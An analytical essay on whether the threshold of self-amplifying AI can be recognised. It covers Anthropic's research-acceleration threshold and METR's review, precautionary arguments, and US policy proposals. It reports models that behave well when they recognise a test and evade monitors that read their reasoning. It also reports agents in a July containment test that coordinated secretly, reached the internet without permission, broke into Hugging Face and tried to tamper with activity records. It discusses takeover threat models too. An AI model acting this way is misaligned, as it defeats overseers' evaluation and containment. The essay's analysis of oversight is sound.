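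Yudkowsky argues that a good warning is useless if everyone waits for someone else to act on it. He cites a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Five of eight groups of three failed to react or report the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

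Yudkowsky thinks people in a group look to each other to see whether there is an emergency, while all trying to look calm. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, but it solves this problem because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He argues that the signs from AI will always be open to dispute, like smoke, and that no event will make it obvious to everyone that it is time to act.

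Yudkowsky adds that even the people closest to an invention often fail to see it coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. The examples are hand-picked, and Yudkowsky acknowledges that other people said "fifty years" when it really was fifty years. He argues that the two situations feel the same to people at the time.

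One reader compares approaching the threshold to rolling a twenty-sided die until it lands on 1. Before every roll, the average number of rolls remaining is twenty, even when the next roll will be a 1. The comparison fits an event that gives no warning, but it fits AI poorly if progress depends on things people can measure, such as the cost of research tasks.

Another reader objects that people respond to fire alarms partly because schools drill them to. A society could likewise choose a somewhat arbitrary sign in advance and practise responding to it. This is the best of the replies because it takes seriously Yudkowsky's own point that alarms work by coordinating people. If they do, an alarm doesn't have to be perfect evidence. But someone still has to choose the sign before the dispute starts, and people have far less experience of runaway AI than of fires.

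Events in 2026 only partly fit Yudkowsky's prediction. Klainerman describes how Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, publicly warned in September that the race towards self-improving superintelligence risked human extinction. His posts drew more than 170 million views within days, colleagues backed him, and Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development. So it had become socially acceptable to raise the alarm, but there was still no agreement, as Klainerman himself considers such predictions irresponsible. Yudkowsky had allowed that the signs might become blatant shortly before the end while experts went on disagreeing, so it is hard to say whether the events of 2026 support his prediction or contradict it.

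### Anthropic's attempt

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect on 8 July, sets a threshold in advance for AI that accelerates AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that one of the two ways to meet it is with a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

The second requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" as much progress in one year as it would expect to make in two without much help from AI. That pace must also be double the fastest it has sustained without that help. It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that the trend will bring even greater acceleration.

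This is much clearer than "AGI", and the last condition comes close to describing self-amplification. The factor of two is still a convention, like half an hour after sunset, and a doubled pace is not the same as self-amplification. The policy also relies on a comparison with how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI, which nobody can observe.

Anthropic had trouble applying the threshold. In May, METR (2026) reviewed one of the company's risk reports and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with poorly designed questions. Anthropic then changed the threshold, according to its August *Risk Report* (2026).

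In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, with a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration.

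The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, so "less than 2" was literally true but misleading. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the researchers involved at both organisations lean towards thinking the models had not. After examining the data for weeks, these researchers still could not tell whether the company had crossed its own threshold four months earlier.

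Zinner also compares successive versions of Anthropic's stock-market filing. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. On 9 November, it wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The next day, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

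The two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going. It also makes sense for the company to use expectations, because researchers have already done the work that caused faster progress by the time a benchmark shows it, so a company that waits for proof will always act late. Four days before the announcement, Cotra, working from METR's report on Anthropic's pace, thought the company had already crossed the line.

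But a forecast is harder to check than a measurement. Anthropic hasn't told the public which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence that Anthropic redacted, and reports that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it redacted the information because it could accelerate other developers. If progress is about to compound, this concern is reasonable, but it also gives companies the strongest excuse to withhold the most useful warnings.

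The public record is misleading even without redactions. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could argue that its pace had barely changed, apart from one jump. The steady acceleration shows up only when METR includes the company's unreleased models.

Anthropic warned in its filing that as Claude does more of the work, the organisation "may lose visibility across certain processes". If that happens, the people best placed to recognise the threshold would understand less of what was happening as they approached it.

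### Tests that a model can recognise

Detecting a loss of control is harder still, because a model may behave differently when it knows someone is testing it. OpenAI found more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, November 2026). In some tests, the new model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

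Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of its tests, researchers will measure 5%. If a later version recognises 90% of them, they will measure 1%. The later version will seem five times safer, although it is just as dangerous in real use.

A model that notices a test isn't necessarily hiding anything, since it could behave exactly as it would have anyway. But this awareness makes good results less informative, and it probably increases with ability, so tests may become least reliable when the stakes are highest. One limitation Anthropic lists for its safety case in its August report is that this awareness may be more common than it believes. Researchers can partly avoid the problem by studying records of real use, as long as they can find the rare cases that matter.

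### Is the threshold already behind us?

Some people in the industry think we have already reached the threshold. Klainerman quotes Elon Musk, who wrote in February 2025 that "we are on the event horizon of the singularity", and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who wrote that June: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started."

An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can return. According to general relativity, a person who fell into a very large black hole would notice nothing special when crossing the horizon. The metaphor therefore suits a threshold that nobody can recognise, but it also means that ordinary life in the following months cannot count as evidence against Altman's claim, since he would predict it.

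If he meant self-amplification, he had little public evidence. In METR's analysis, Anthropic's pace began to rise only after October 2025, four months after he wrote. OpenAI might have been ahead of Anthropic, but its loss curve didn't steepen until 2026. If he meant a strict point of no return, the claim was probably false, because the AI systems of 2025 depended on people for electricity, chips and most of the research, and governments could have stopped the companies if they had wanted to. He may have meant only that competition had made stopping politically unlikely, but that is a judgement about how people will behave, which could change.

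Klainerman doubts that anyone has crossed the threshold. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has proposed better algorithms for training the language model it runs on, but he doesn't count such improvements as a self-sustaining process. Burtsev's definition allows people to remain part of the process, so progress could compound long before it met Klainerman's standard.

Anthropic's declaration is more useful than Altman's because it can be shown to be wrong. It will be wrong if the company's next models don't improve at twice the old pace, or if something other than AI explains the improvement, and people with access to the company's data will be able to check.

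### Can evidence count against the claim?

A critic could object that a threshold nobody can identify is unfalsifiable. Believers can say it lies just ahead if nothing happens, or that we have passed it if progress speeds up. Price's version is open to this objection because his window doesn't close until 2200, so nobody making policy today will live to see it fail.

Researchers can test a claim that an event will happen even if they can't predict when. Seismologists can't give the date of Tokyo's next great earthquake, but they can measure the strain on a fault and dig for traces of earlier earthquakes, and this evidence could show that a fault is inactive. Similarly, the claim that AI progress will reach a tipping point depends on a mechanism, which researchers can test without knowing the date.

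The charge does succeed against anyone who dismisses a slow year as uninformative but treats a fast one as confirmation. If the world would look the same whether the threshold was near or far, then what we see can't be evidence that it is near. In the discussion below Yudkowsky's essay, a critic made the related point that although a strong AI might already exist in a secret laboratory, the absence of any sign of one is at least weak evidence that it doesn't.

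The most informative evidence about self-amplification would come from companies where AI does nearly all the research. Suppose the share of Anthropic's research that AI does under light supervision rose from 26% to over 90%, while its computing power kept growing at the old rate. A single disappointing release would be very weak evidence against compounding gains, but it would be strong evidence if progress stayed at about twice its former pace through several generations of models, or slowed down. Careful estimates of r clearly below 1 would also be strong evidence, as would experiments in which teams with the newest models contributed no more to the next system than teams with older ones.

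A long plateau on realistic work would be evidence against machines reaching human level. If AI systems still failed at half of ordinary freelance projects after ten more years of heavy investment, it would be much easier to answer Price's challenge to name something that biology can do and machines can't.

Gradual loss of control is testable too. A hospital or a tax office could switch off its AI systems for a week every year and record how well its staff managed. If they still managed almost as well without AI, even as they delegated more work to it over the years, the fear of irreversible dependence would look exaggerated.

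A sudden takeover would be the hardest threshold to recognise in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI system with bad goals to behave well until it is strong enough to take over, so years of good behaviour would be as consistent with their theory as with the theory that AI is safe. Evidence against their theory would have to come from inside the models, using methods that reliably identify a system's goals. Researchers have begun to translate models' internal activity into words, but not yet reliably enough to settle the question.

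## What should be done about a threshold no one can locate?

People can start watching for the threshold before they can locate it, because monitoring AI companies is a small burden compared with the harm it might prevent. More burdensome measures, such as an international halt, need a stronger case, since they would delay AI's benefits and give governments a great deal of power over research. By 5 December 2026, a few of the less burdensome measures were in force, but every plan to limit how fast AI develops was still a draft or a bill.

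### Big bang, low bar

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price argues that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. He wanted a slogan as memorable as "correlation is not causation" so that scientists and journalists would have no excuse for forgetting this.

Price takes part of the argument from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room treats many people who are fine as possible heart attack patients, because missing a real heart attack could be fatal. A criminal court lets some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is worse. The doctor and the judge may be equally unsure, but they lean in opposite directions because they fear different mistakes. Price thinks the worst mistake about AI would be to dismiss a real threat to the species, so people who dismiss the worry have to show that they are almost certainly right, while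 people who raise it only have to show that it is credible.

His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing the crew of seven. Cold weather had made the O-rings, elastic seals in the booster rockets, fail. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, which supplied the seals, had predicted a catastrophe in a memo six months earlier. On the day before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, he and four colleagues argued against launching for hours. Thiokol's managers agreed at first and recommended a delay. NASA officials were appalled, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. The managers then overruled their engineers.

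The officials should have required proof of safety instead of proof of danger. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but the physicist Richard Feynman found that its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, so the engineers' estimate was much closer.

Price acknowledges that AI is a harder case. Boisjoly's team had designed the system they were worried about, whereas nobody has built a superintelligence, and leading AI researchers disagree about the danger. NASA also had procedures for hearing its engineers' warnings, although those procedures failed. When Price wrote in 2023, no institution was responsible for hearing such warnings about AI.

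Price suggests commercial aviation as a standard of safety. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, roughly one flight in ten million has one. He offers this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. Häggström's estimate of roughly 10% over a century is a million times higher.

This is a reasonable test for whether to take a risk seriously, but it is unworkable as a safety standard, because nobody could show that the risk from any new technology was below 1 in 10 million. In one sense it isn't even strict enough. A crash might kill 150 people, while extinction would kill eight billion, so the risk from AI would have to be about 1 in 500 trillion to match the expected deaths from one flight.

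### Arguments can be wrong too

Suppose experts report that the chance of a disaster is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance if the experts' argument is sound. The full probability is:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

If one such argument in a thousand has a serious flaw, and the chance of disaster in that case is one in a thousand, the second half of the formula comes to one in a million. The overall risk is then a thousand times higher than the experts' figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that they made a mistake.

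Serious mistakes are fairly common. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. In 1954 American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model had left out a reaction. Physicists ran a particle collider at Brookhaven for five years relying on a flawed safety argument. It rested partly on the Earth's survival so far, but nobody would be around to notice if the Earth hadn't survived. When other researchers repaired the argument, they estimated an even lower risk.

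Anyone who puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million needs an argument that is almost certain to be right. Thorstad's case against an intelligence explosion is serious, but it depends on judgements about economics and the history of science that could easily be wrong.

The formula also lowers very high estimates. If an argument puts the chance of extinction at 99%, there may still be a 20% chance that the argument is flawed. If the risk would be 10% in that case, the overall chance of extinction is about 81%. Yudkowsky and Soares have to allow for mistakes as much as their critics do.

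### What a seat belt costs

In his 2013 essay, Price credits Tallinn with comparing concern about catastrophic risk to wearing a seat belt. Wearing one makes sense even if a crash is unlikely, and even though seat belts occasionally make injuries worse. Price adds that many people don't wear them in taxis, perhaps because caution seems uncool or they don't want to hurt the driver's feelings. He thinks worrying about the end of the world has a similar image problem.

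The seat belt comparison works well for precautions that impose little burden. But a seat belt doesn't slow the journey, and some proposals for AI would effectively halt its development.

A simple calculation separates the two. Suppose a disaster has probability p and would cost L, and a precaution costs C and removes a fraction f of the risk. The precaution is worth its cost if p × f × L is greater than C, or:

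p > C ÷ (f × L)

Let p be the probability of the disaster. If the disaster would cost a million units, an audit that costs one unit and removes 1% of the risk is worthwhile when p is above 0.01%. A halt that costs 10,000 units and removes half of the risk is worthwhile only when p is above 2%. These numbers are invented, but they show how someone who accepts Price's rule could support audits and still oppose a halt. Price asked for little in 2023, mainly that people worried about present risks work with those worried about future ones.

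### Pascal's mugger

One objection is that if we set the bar for taking a threat seriously low enough, absurd threats will clear it. In a thought experiment that philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to save a trillion lives by magic in return. You are almost sure he is lying, but a trillion lives multiplied by even a minute chance that he is honest seems to justify handing it over. If you still refuse, he can promise more lives.

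Ord and colleagues answer a version of the objection, that their reasoning might seem to forbid dropping a pencil because nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. They reply that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out.

Unlike the pencil, AI has a plausible mechanism for causing a catastrophe, and parts of it, such as training that produces goals nobody chose, have already appeared in experiments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at everything. They could all be wrong, but a 10% chance is far higher than the tiny probability that the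 mugger's threat is real.

The objection is more serious for Price's wording than for the case of AI. His rule has no cutoff for risks too small or strange to bother with, so it needs a further condition, such as a credible mechanism. The rule also applies to the risks of going without advanced AI, since AI might one day prevent a pandemic that would otherwise kill billions. People who follow the rule would have to take both dangers seriously, but it gives them no way to decide which one to accept.

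### Lives lost by waiting

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes the strongest case for accepting the danger from AI. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, which here is the ageing and disease that eventually kill nearly everyone. In reply to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he writes that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" (quoted in the newsletter Import AI, 2026).

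A much simpler calculation than Bostrom's shows the tradeoff between delay and risk. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.7% of the population. Suppose a successful superintelligence would end those deaths, while a failed one would kill everybody. If developers went ahead now with a 20% risk of failure, they could expect to save 80% of the people alive today. Waiting ten years would raise that figure to about 84% if it cut the risk to 10%, even after the deaths in the meantime, but would lower it to about 79% if it cut the risk only to 15%.

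So the case for delay depends on how quickly the delay makes AI safer, and a pause that nobody used for safety research would be hard to defend. The calculation also makes a generous assumption about what superintelligence would achieve. Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that people could get many of the benefits, including new medicines, from less autonomous or more specialised AI. If he is right, waiting would lead to far fewer deaths than calculated.

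Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist. In an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he left out the question of which timing would minimise existential risk, and that other factors matter too. Counting future generations would change the answer a great deal, because extinction would prevent all their lives, whereas a ten-year delay would only make them wait for the benefits.

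Under many of the assumptions Bostrom tried, the best strategy was to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment. Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) quotes his summary, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This strategy relies more on locating the threshold than an earlier pause would, because developers have to know when they have reached AGI. Researchers couldn't tell whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold, and an AI that was speeding up its own development would leave less time to notice.

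### False alarms and new powers

In March 2023 many leading AI scientists signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Companies went ahead, and the models they trained next caused no catastrophe. Critics can reasonably count this as a false alarm, while the signatories can reply that a safe outcome doesn't show the precaution was pointless. But the public can't easily distinguish a sensible precaution from a mistaken prediction, and people who have heard several alarms without seeing a disaster may ignore the next one. An emergency room can tolerate many false positives because each leads to only a few extra tests, but a government that halted the whole AI industry by mistake might not be able to halt it again.

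Stopping AI would also require powers that a government could abuse. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed law might let officials slow every company except a favourite. Scher and colleagues propose concentrating AI chips in monitored buildings and tracking researchers, and they acknowledge that their plan could help an authoritarian government.

They reply that the present course is more dangerous, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. They propose narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards. Their comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is close, but if it is fifty years away, people would live under the new controls for decades while it was still far off.

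### Present harms

A 2023 editorial in Nature urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" because AI already poses risks. It suggested that stories about all-powerful machines help technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation.

Price replies that there is no need to choose, because good regulation has to deal with both kinds of risk, and decisions about today's AI may restrict what people can do later. He also criticizes Nature's editors for dismissing the worries of scientists such as Stuart Russell as fearmongering without nearly enough expertise to be sure. He calls this "little short of reckless" when the stakes are so high.

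Price's point about expertise doesn't settle whether worrying about existential risk distracts from present harms. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) find some steps in that argument weak. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, while existential risk was in the news, but they find no evidence that the warnings caused the growth and think ChatGPT more likely caused both. More investment wouldn't necessarily distract from present harms either, since some of it could go towards reducing them.

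Money and attention are still limited, as Price admits. A regulator with twenty staff who spend the year on superintelligence can't also investigate biased hiring software. The conflict is smallest for measures that help with both problems, such as independent audits and rules that make developers pay for the harm their systems cause.

### What each policy has to get right

| Policy | What people have to recognise | Status on 5 December 2026 |
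|---|---|---|
| More visibility | Signs of acceleration, early enough to act | Partly law, partly voluntary |
| Limits on speed | How fast AI is improving | Discussion draft in the US Congress |
| Ban on precursors | Which traits come before the danger | Bill in the US Congress |
| International halt | A limit that is certainly low enough | Researchers' proposal |
| Resilience | Which kinds of harm to prepare for | Mostly recommendations |

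Chan and colleagues set three priorities for governments: improving visibility, finding ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion, and preparing to live through one. To improve visibility, they suggest that companies give governments and auditors standard reports on how much research AI does, how people supervise it and what goes wrong. Inspectors could also work inside the companies, as they do at American nuclear power stations.

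Some of this has begun. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) says that California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and that New York will do the same from January. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body, the SI Force, has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. But Chan and colleagues say existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI that companies use for their own research or don't specify what to measure.

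Information is useful only if somebody can act on it. In a September letter to the US Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups argued that transparency will fall short without binding federal standards. Transparency is still a good first step because it makes other measures possible, but it can't stop a company that sees the danger and continues anyway.

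Limiting how fast AI develops requires less knowledge of where the threshold is, because the limit would apply to compounding gains even if no one had noticed they were compounding. The draft SAFE AI Act would let CAISI, an AI standards body in the US Commerce Department, require companies to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or in what they put into development. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

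Regulators would have trouble measuring the speed. Estimates of Anthropic's acceleration varied widely with the method, so a company could argue for months about whether it had broken the limit. Computing power is easier to measure, but a company with better algorithms could improve quickly without using more of it.

Timing is a bigger problem. The sponsors, Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy (the only Republican), released an outline in November, which Jacobs' office announced in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and then a discussion draft. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately gain emergency powers to halt AI systems, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. Even if the bill became law in January 2027, those measures would not start until July 2028, by which time AI could be carrying out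 months-long research projects.

Two other bills would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, while Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Neither has passed, and the current Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them in the next one.

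Anthropic has circulated a draft with a much higher bar, which would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) adds that officials would have to show a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. This requirement would protect companies from officials who abuse their powers, but it would also put the burden of proof where NASA put it in 1986. If nobody could locate the threshold, officials could rarely show that a danger was imminent.

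The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would pause advanced AI development and outlaw both superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. This approach relies on lawmakers being able to name the warning signs even if they can't locate the threshold. Aguirre similarly proposes strict limits on AI that combines high autonomy, broad abilities and superior intelligence, backed by hard caps on computing power.

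Such a list could easily be too broad or too narrow. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected in the title of a November article that the Sanders bill "would criminalize today's AI". A list that covers existing systems would require people to give up ones they already use, while a narrower list might miss a dangerous system with an unexpected mix of abilities. Reason also reports that Casar now wants the next Congress to prioritize a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. That would target self-amplification directly, but lawmakers would have to decide how much AI may help with building AI before the ban applies.

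Nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, so Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose limits low enough to stop well short of one. Under their draft agreement of November 2025, the United States and China would lead a ban on training any model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. Inspectors would monitor training above 10^22 operations. Nobody could keep more than 16 leading AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building.

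A limit on training wouldn't stay effective by itself, because algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After four years, a model trained at the legal limit could do what would have taken 81 times as much computing at the start. So they would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, while allowing specialised AI such as self-driving cars. They say research bans are normally a bad idea, but see no alternative in this case.

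They reply to proposals for a later pause that training must stop before it produces a system that can automate much of AI research. After that, inspectors would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. That point may be close, or already past. AI already does about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development with only light supervision, and better organization could raise that share without any new training. The agreement would probably need stricter rules now than when it was written.

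They acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist. They estimate that a halt by the United States alone would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, so the plan depends on the two rivals trusting each other's inspectors.

Of the possible responses, building resilience requires the least foresight. Chan and colleagues recommend emergency plans, war games, better medical defences against AI-designed diseases and AI tools that help citizens detect abuses of power. A hospital that can still work without its AI is better off wherever the threshold is. Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that there is a critical threshold, can support such measures as readily as people who fear one.

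But defence can be slower than attack. A virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to patients one by one. Scher and colleagues expect a superintelligence to find at least one weapon that nobody could defend against in time. Resilience would therefore help most against misuse and gradual loss of control, and least against a machine trying to defeat the defences.

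Containment has already failed on a small scale. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work on cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. Chan and colleagues describe how the agents instead coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with records of their actions. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring companies to run some automated research on networks with no outside connection. This precaution is fairly cheap and doesn't require knowing how close the threshold is.

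The main disagreement is about when to move from light measures to burdensome ones. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare in advance and then act as evidence emerges. Scher and colleagues don't expect the evidence to come in time, although their plan would also start with transparency and build up in stages. Lawmakers could narrow this disagreement by choosing a trigger now. For example, a limit on speed could take effect automatically once AI was doing half of a company's research under light supervision. The figure would be arbitrary, but outside auditors could check whether a company had reached it, and nobody would first have to settle where the threshold is.
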